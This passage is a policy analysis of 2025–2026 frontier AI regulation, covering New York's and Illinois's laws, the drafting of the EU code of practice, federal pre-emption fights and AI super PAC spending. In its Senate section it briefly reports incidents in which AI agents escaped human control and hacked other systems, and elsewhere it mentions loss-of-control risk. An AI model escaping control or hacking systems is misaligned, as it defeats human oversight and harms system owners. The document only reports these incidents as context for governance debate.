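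The revenue threshold also leaves a gap because, as in California, companies below it would not need a safety framework even if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which was thought to be doing large training runs without earning revenue. City & State New York noted that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue.

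The new office, in the Department of Financial Services, may turn out to be the sponsors' most valuable gain. It can require developers to report or publish more information without a new law. The department also has years of experience regulating cybersecurity. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", which was fair on deadlines and fines for repeat violations, but unlike California's law, it did not protect whistleblowers.

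### How Illinois got audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) names Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project among the advocates who helped shape the bill. His organization had sponsored SB 53, whose audit requirement was removed shortly before it passed. Didech had proposed audits in another bill too, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which would also have regulated chatbots.

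Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, contains an audit clause very close to the one that New York lawmakers removed in June 2025. Both clauses require large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and both require the auditor to provide a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls.

Illinois added rules to keep the auditor independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

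The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and followed its own safety framework, but does not decide whether the framework is good enough. Wisor acknowledged that a company could do everything it promised and still release something risky. Large developers must register from January 2027, but they don't need a framework or an audit until 2028.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill before it passed. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The bill passed the House 110–0, according to The X Radio, and only five senators voted against it.

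Illinois probably went further partly because developers could accept an audit requirement more easily than a ban on risky releases. The bill also let developers follow a designated federal law instead of the whole state act, provided that the federal law required equivalent audits. California and New York may let federal rules replace only their incident reporting. OpenAI had sought a similarly broad exemption in California. Its representative told Illinois senators in April that aligned laws in the three states could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

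OpenAI may also have preferred a different law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published certain safety documents. AnIntent, a technology blog, repeats another site's claim that OpenAI had supported that bill. If so, OpenAI's support for audits does not mean that it had come to favor stricter regulation in general.

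### An industry ceiling or a rising floor

San Francisco Public Press makes the strongest case that industry limited how strict state regulation could be. It calculates that the industry-friendly provisions added to New York's law match California's text by about 95%. Developers had asked for alignment with SB 53, and Hochul granted it in her redline. New York's bill also lost the release ban and the early reporting of stolen weights, both of which California's legislators had already abandoned.

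Bores drew the opposite conclusion, that New York had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling". The changes he could cite in December 2025 were useful but fairly easy for developers to meet. Illinois strengthened his argument seven months later by adopting independent audits, which a fixed ceiling at California's level should have kept out of Illinois as well.

Illinois combined California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and registration requirement. But it returned to California's weaker wording on safety plans and left out New York's broad rulemaking power. Each legislature seems to have chosen from what the earlier ones had passed, and Illinois did not adopt some of the changes that sponsors had fought hardest to win in New York.

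The table and the Illinois law support the rising-floor view for disclosure and outside checks, and the ceiling view for decisions about release. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would both have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Both governors rejected the ban, and Illinois did not enact one. Wisor now wants outside evaluators to help judge when a model is ready for release, which would bring state law much closer to regulating release decisions that Newsom and Hochul left to developers.

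## Who shaped the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the American states, outside organizations had to persuade legislators to adopt their wording. The European Union instead appointed independent experts, several of them from such organizations, to write detailed rules for frontier developers. Their code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, calls for outsiders to test many of the most advanced models before release, which no American state requires. But the experts were adding detail to a law that politicians had already passed, and the developers had easier access to the experts than most other participants did.

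### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal mainly regulated AI by its use, with stricter rules for systems used in decisions such as hiring. A general-purpose model has too many uses to fit easily into this scheme. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Both positions included rules for general-purpose AI, and Parliament's were more detailed.

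The Future of Life Institute had argued since 2021 that the AI Act should cover general-purpose systems. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organizations backed an AI Now Institute paper that opposed exempting them. Outside groups raised the issue early, but *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the anti-lobbying group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, credits ChatGPT with putting general-purpose AI firmly on the political agenda.

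Some governments resisted, as well as companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a deal that December after a 36-hour session. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the deal severely weakened most of the binding duties.

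But the three governments did not get pure self-regulation. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to these models. The Act left the details to a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the duties entered the Act so late that they were vague, and that formal technical standards would have taken too long to write.

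The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It is unclear who proposed this number. Negotiators agreed on it about six weeks after the White House chose 10^26. The difference mattered at the time because GPT-4's training, by Epoch AI's estimate, took about twice as many operations as the European threshold but far fewer than the American one.

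### What a developer gains by signing

Signing the code is voluntary, although the Act itself is binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that a developer can show it complies with the Act by signing the code and following it, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, though. A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules.

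Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that complying without the code would take far more work, because a company would have to show that its own methods are as effective as the code's. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a nonprofit that studies how to govern advanced AI. If they are right, the code also affects companies that reject it, because officials will probably compare those companies' methods with it.

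### The people who wrote it

The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the Commission, started the drafting in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities. It divided the work among four groups and chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

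| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| Technical measures to reduce risk | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
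| Governance measures to reduce risk | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament | Anka Reuel, Stanford University; Markus Anderljung, GovAI |

The AI Office required the drafters to have no financial interest in the outcome. Several had already worked on frontier AI policy, including Rajkumar, who did so in the British government, and Anderljung, who led the paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. Critics of the safety movement could object that the chairs came from a fairly small circle, though Schaake was better known for her work on democracy and the power of technology companies.

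The chairs published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and March 11, 2025. After each one, participants could comment in writing and at meetings. *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (European Commission, 2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. The chairs had about three weeks to consider them all. The third draft came out roughly a month late, and the final text missed the Act's deadline of May 2.

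### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Issue | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
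| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer can find no qualified tester |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination |
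| Other risks | Developers may add them | Developers consider a list of examples | Developers must look for them in five broad categories, including fundamental rights |
| Serious incidents | Report them and near-misses | Report them; near-misses are optional | Report them within two to 15 days, depending on the type |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By the time of release | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
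| Publication | Safety framework and reports, with redactions | Public versions, with redactions | Summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce risk |

The provision on outside testing got weaker, then stronger. In notes to the second draft, the chairs explained that developers had objected to strict requirements because qualified testers were scarce. Developers also feared that testing would turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants insisted on compulsory testing. The chairs responded by limiting compulsory testing to certain cases and stressed that developers could disagree with the testers' recommendations.

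By the spring, interface, a think tank in Berlin, was asking for the opposite approach, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only if a developer had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. The final text makes outside testing the default and gives a public call lasting 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an adequate search. Interface got most of what it asked for, though the chairs may have made the same choice without it. They also added an exemption interface had not requested, for models about as safe as earlier ones.

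The provision on external risk assessments is good evidence that outsiders could win something developers opposed. Industry groups were still calling such assessments "burdensome" in March, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. But the provision does not give outsiders a veto, because if no suitable evaluator responds to the developer's call, the developer can test the model itself, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty.

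The chairs wrote that participants liked the idea of incident reporting but wanted to know which incidents counted as serious and how to report them. They did not credit any change to a particular group. The final reporting deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including violations of fundamental rights. A developer must report an incident even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model was involved.

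The five-day rule explicitly covers theft of a model's weights, so the code kept an early warning that sponsors in California and New York had lost.

Developers got more of what they wanted on reports to the AI Office. The first draft would have required them to send the office the same safety report they used internally, and to send it before deciding to release a model. The chairs stopped requiring the report to be the internal one after some participants argued that this might lead company lawyers to restrict staff research on risks. They also moved the deadline to the time of release after developers complained that an earlier one might suggest they needed permission.

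### Why rights groups did worse than safety groups

All the versions in the table require developers to assess whether a model could help people build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, and whether humans could lose control of it. Safety groups therefore never had to fight for their main concerns. Discrimination was in the first two drafts, but the third moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

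Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers that the two companies sent to EU governments, and found that both had requested it in identical words. The papers are strong evidence that the companies wanted the change and had coordinated, but weaker evidence of why the chairs agreed to it, because the chairs also had a legal argument. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to "high-impact capabilities", and a much weaker model can also discriminate.

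CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disputes that interpretation. Its signers included the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. They also worried about risks to children because the third draft had made checks for sexual abuse material optional. They pointed out that legislators who had negotiated the Act thought the draft's definition was too narrow. They rejected the argument that such risks arise more clearly once another company builds a model into a product, and are better handled then. Their reason was that training choices affect these risks too.

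The signers quoted another of the drafters' justifications, that a safety framework "many companies are already using" would make compliance easier. This helps explain why safety groups and rights groups got different results. Developers' existing frameworks covered weapons and cyberattacks, but according to the letter, only one of those the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child abuse material. The drafters could include safety groups' priorities largely by building on company practice, while rights groups were asking for something new.

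The two camps partly overlapped. The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank that works on general-purpose AI, also signed the letter. Privitera and his fellow drafters had originally included discrimination, so specialists in severe risks did not entirely ignore present harms.

Rights groups recovered part of what they had lost. The final text names only four risks that every developer must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The text's examples of these include discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. A developer has to consider these risks but can still conclude that its model does not pose them on a systemic scale.

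Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the return of fundamental rights and reported that the final code reflected most of the organization's recommendations. But large technology companies founded Partnership on AI and several remain members, so its success is weak evidence of what organizations without such ties can achieve.

### Access to the drafters

Companies and civil society each complained that the other had too much influence. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right by headcount, but the AI Office had also invited developers to private workshops with the chairs. About half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American.

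Everyone else took part in larger online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found that participants there had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or type comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops, but several participants said they never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said officials told them at that point to expect only minor changes.

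Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less critical and saw the arrangement as a possible compromise. The Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, and the developers would have to carry out the rules. Even so, unequal access probably mattered more than the number of participants. An anonymous employee of a nonprofit told the investigators that large technology companies had more policy staff than all civil society organizations combined.

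Critics also complained to the EU Ombudsman about possible conflicts of interest among the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process (Euronews, 2025). One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of a think tank in the group. Insiders said the consultants mainly organized meetings and summarized comments. A biased summary could still have misled the chairs, but there is no public evidence of one.

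Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

Industry's fiercest objections may have been about copyright rather than safety. The anonymous nonprofit employee said that industry had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright." The drafters weakened several copyright provisions in March. For example, a duty to check whether other organizations' datasets were lawful became a duty to make reasonable efforts to find out about them. The copyright dispute may have reduced the opposition that safety groups faced.

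### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere, as well as the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it follows the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign any of the code, and it kept to that decision in July. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that such an early refusal cannot have been a judgment on the final wording.

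Developers had leverage over the drafters because they could refuse to sign the code. Some EU officials wanted large American companies to sign, partly because their signatures would show confidence in the Commission's policies, and an anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without them the code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its position. It could have given the code general validity, which would have made the code the official way of judging compliance whether or not anyone signed.

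IAPP reported that, even after the concessions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in a press release that the final code was too prescriptive, though it acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, thought that developers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse for ignoring the code.

### How much power the drafters had

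The chairs clearly shaped the code rather than just recording a compromise. They made outside testing the default despite industry objections, and set reporting deadlines where the Act asks only for reports without "undue delay". Few advocacy groups get that much control over a text. The chairs seem to have had the most power where the Act was vague and the question was technical.

The safety chairs could not go beyond the Act, however, and in a statement published with the final text they wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Whistleblowing is a likely example. The second draft had a separate commitment with detailed measures such as anonymous reporting channels. The final text mostly reduces this to examples of a healthy company culture, including not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities. The chairs called on the AI Office to set up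 its own channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protections were too limited.

The chairs wrote the safety chapter for about five to 15 developers, but only the Commission could change which companies it covered. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the law's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add other criteria or make it easier for developers to contest their status. The chairs wanted the rules to cover fewer companies than the law might, while in the United States the concern in 2026 was that a threshold of 10^26 would miss capable models.

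The Commission also appointed the chairs, and the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout. The chairs were independent in that they had no stake in a developer and could criticize officials publicly, as they did when they asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. But they could not push through a text without the Commission's approval.

The last changes to the code are the hardest to attribute. After publication, Benifei and four other members of Parliament accused the Commission of letting provisions on public transparency be removed, and rules on assessing and reducing risk be weakened, at the last minute. They said that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. If the Commission released the chairs' last draft and the AI Office's comments on it, outsiders could see whether the chairs had chosen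 to cut these provisions or had been told to.

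## Federal pre-emption and election spending

Unlike the European Union, the United States still has no AI law at the federal level, and since 2025 outside organizations have spent much of their effort trying to stop federal politicians from overriding state laws. OpenAI and some of the industry's richest investors want a single national standard, so the dispute is a test of whether these organizations can win when much of the industry opposes them. Every attempt to override state laws by statute has failed so far, but the organizations had allies with more power over the outcome than they did.

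### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants.

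Developers disagreed about pre-emption. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to relieve companies of the growing number of state AI bills. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay that June, arguing that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban and that Congress had no plan of its own.

AI safety groups campaigned hard against the moratorium, including Encode, which issued open letters. But 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also wrote to Congress to oppose it, and the moratorium would have reduced their own powers. Republicans held the Senate and could have passed it without Democratic votes, so a letter from Republican governors probably carried more weight than one from a nonprofit.

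Marsha Blackburn mattered most among the senators. She is a Republican from Tennessee, where state law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium that would have exempted some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, but abandoned the deal a day later, after child-safety advocates and others objected that the exemptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

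Senators opposed pre-emption less strongly than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to fail, so its supporters had little to gain by voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Concerns about child safety and states' rights seem to have influenced the outcome more than catastrophic risk did. Safety groups may have helped bring these objections together, but showing how much they helped would require messages between Blackburn's staff and the advocates.

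The vote still mattered a great deal for frontier AI because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had yet become law. Under a moratorium, California and New York could not have enforced them, or could have done so only by giving up federal money.

### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders in the House tried again late in 2025, this time seeking to attach pre-emption to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after opposition from both parties. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome.

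Developers and investors had more influence here. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, notes that OpenAI and Altman had written in favor of pre-emption shortly before the order. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped fund the campaign against the RAISE Act, influenced the order's contents. The newsletter is openly hostile to the people it lists, and its evidence on the order is second-hand.

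Outside organizations could not stop the order because it did not need a vote in Congress. But an order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois later required audits. The order may have made some legislators more cautious, but that would be hard to detect from the laws that passed.

### How the order on model testing got shorter

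By the spring of 2026 the White House was also considering some oversight of its own, partly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The order Trump signed in June lets developers submit models for classified testing before release. Submission is voluntary, and the government gets at most 30 days.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The analysis cites media reports that David Sacks had persuaded Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project adds that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly joined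 Sacks in lobbying Trump in May.

If these reports are right, a few people with direct access to the president weakened the order before outside organizations had a text to comment on. The change left the government less time for testing, though a longer period would also have been non-binding. A developer could apparently release its model even if the testers had not finished or had found a problem. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and consider an independent authority that could license advanced models.

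### Three years of pre-emption in exchange for audits

On June 4, two days after news of the testing order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, their 269-page draft offered federal safety rules in return for pre-emption, which would expire after three years.

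Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks that cover how they manage catastrophic risk from models used internally. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that large developers would also need an audit every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires.

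A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would still be able to enforce the standards, but states could not tighten their own rules on model development for three years.

Safety groups opposed the draft even though it contained much of what they had asked for. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". His group had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, and Encode aimed its petition at her too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it protected people too little to justify pre-emption.

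House Democrats also rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from labor, civil society and industry. OpenAI's own plan was close to the draft's basic bargain, while Anthropic's set much stricter conditions for pre-emption.

In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions from the larger draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill kept independent audits and, according to the sponsors' summary, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors have since been rewriting it to spare stronger state laws, which is a concession to the critics, although the sponsors also needed Democratic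 votes. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The Senate draft and the September letter

The Senate was negotiating a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September 11 Reuters report on the bill, whose sources were two Senate aides and two other people. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

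Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) led the talks. They had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

On September 16, 20 organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, made three main demands:

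- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine the most advanced models, including before a company uses them internally.
- Federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further.

The letter cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human control and hacked other systems, to support these demands. It called the demands a minimum and said that whistleblower protection and rules to protect children from chatbots also deserved attention. It did not propose a compute threshold or say which agency should set the standards.

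The signers included Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But more than half of the 20 were not mainly AI safety groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, among them Alex Bores, who had lost his race for Congress in June.

Reuters reported the Senate's proposed blocking power five days before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Some signers had been asking for controls on release since SB 1047, so they may have influenced the negotiators before the letter. Anthropic had also called for such a power in June, and a developer's support probably made the idea easier for senators to defend. Establishing where the idea came from would require the early drafts and the senators' correspondence.

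### Two networks of election money

While Congress negotiated, both sides also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its rival, Public First, formed a few months later. Both are networks with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

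The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
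| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, at least $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Donors who stay secret | Those who give to its affiliated nonprofit | Sources of another $30 million to its affiliated nonprofit |
| Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | About $13 million to $15 million for him |
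| Notable November results | Lost the South Carolina Senate race after spending $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Helped defeat a Republican in Colorado; its candidate lost in Alabama |

Published totals vary because sources count different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in fundraising. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, counts only $80.8 million in federal filings, raised by three of the network's super PACs. Money from the nonprofit's secret donors and pledges not yet paid may explain part of the gap.

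Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their leading figures had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 17 committees that had raised more than $237 million by June but spent only $54 million. Two Meta committees holding $65 million, for example, were still dormant that month. White's tracker puts the AI super PACs' spending on congressional races over the whole cycle at $79 million, across 68 seats.

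The filings do not always show who received the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic's money makes it harder to claim that outside organizations matched the industry. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections. But if the donation pays for the nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit has more of its remaining money left for campaigning. Campaign Legal Center describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as companies using their wealth to choose the people who will regulate them. On this evidence, the election was partly a fight between outside organizations and industry, and partly a fight between Anthropic and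 the backers of OpenAI.

### The race that Alex Bores lost

About a quarter of the AI super PACs' congressional spending went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District. One of those super PACs, Leading the Future, wanted to defeat the candidate Alex Bores because he had championed the RAISE Act. Its strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had punished a few critics in 2024 to make other politicians afraid to criticize the industry.

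Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on June 23. Bores's supporters in Public First had spent considerably more than his opponents, so his defeat is weak evidence that industry money can remove a legislator who regulates AI. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry got rid of one opponent without gaining a vote in Congress against regulation. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

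The effect on other politicians may have been greater. A legislator elsewhere could have seen the race and decided that an AI bill was not worth facing an $8 million campaign against her. But she could also have noticed that even more money was now available to defend her. Interviews with legislators who dropped AI bills in 2026 would be better evidence than Bores's result.

### What the November results say about AI

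Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By Sledge's count just before the election, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Backing likely winners changes few results, though it can earn goodwill and makes a super PAC's success rate look impressive.

Its one large bet on a close race failed when the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham in South Carolina. Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

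Public First's record was mixed. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it spent $960,000 in a primary supporting the Alabama Republican who lost in November. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Democrats did so well nationally that it is difficult to credit or blame AI money for any of these outcomes. White's finding that the side with tech money lost nine of 12 competitive races also mostly reflects cryptocurrency spending, which exceeded $64 million in Ohio alone.

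Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to anger over data centers, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. People who vote against data centers because of their electricity bills may have no opinion about safety frameworks.

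The advertising is another reason not to treat the election as a referendum on AI safety. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Viewers would not have learned from ads like these that the super PACs were spending because of the candidates' positions on AI.

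The election results still changed what Congress is likely to do. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the results upended Republican plans to override state laws. Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption. He estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they would need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and two-thirds of the House, so a law probably needs Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the Republican defeat makes Trump more likely to sign, which is plausible, though Trump's decision is hard to predict.

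### Blocking a measure and passing one

Stopping a federal bill is usually much easier than passing one, because opponents need to win only once, in the House, the Senate or the White House. The 2025 moratorium was unusually hard to stop because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's party controlled both chambers. Its defeat is therefore good evidence that pre-emption can be beaten despite strong industry support, but weaker evidence of what AI safety groups could have done without governors, attorneys general and child-safety advocates.

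The moratorium's defeat also fits Revanur's point that a common enemy unites people more easily than a common proposal. Blackburn wanted to protect musicians and children, the governors wanted to keep their powers, and Encode wanted rules for frontier models, but all three could support the same amendment. The September letter made proposals but left many details of a federal law open.

Blocking pre-emption may have improved the terms later offered. In 2025 Congress considered ten years of pre-emption with no safety rules in return. A year later the House draft offered three years of pre-emption with audits, and by September senators were discussing a power to block releases. Outside organizations deserve some credit because they helped keep the state laws alive, so anyone who wanted to override those laws had to offer something in return. But by then Mythos and the summer's incidents had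 also made the dangers more obvious, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for federal rules.

If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be easy to check how many of the September letter's requests it meets. It will be harder to tell how much of that would have passed without the signers, since Anthropic's June plan asks for many of the same things.

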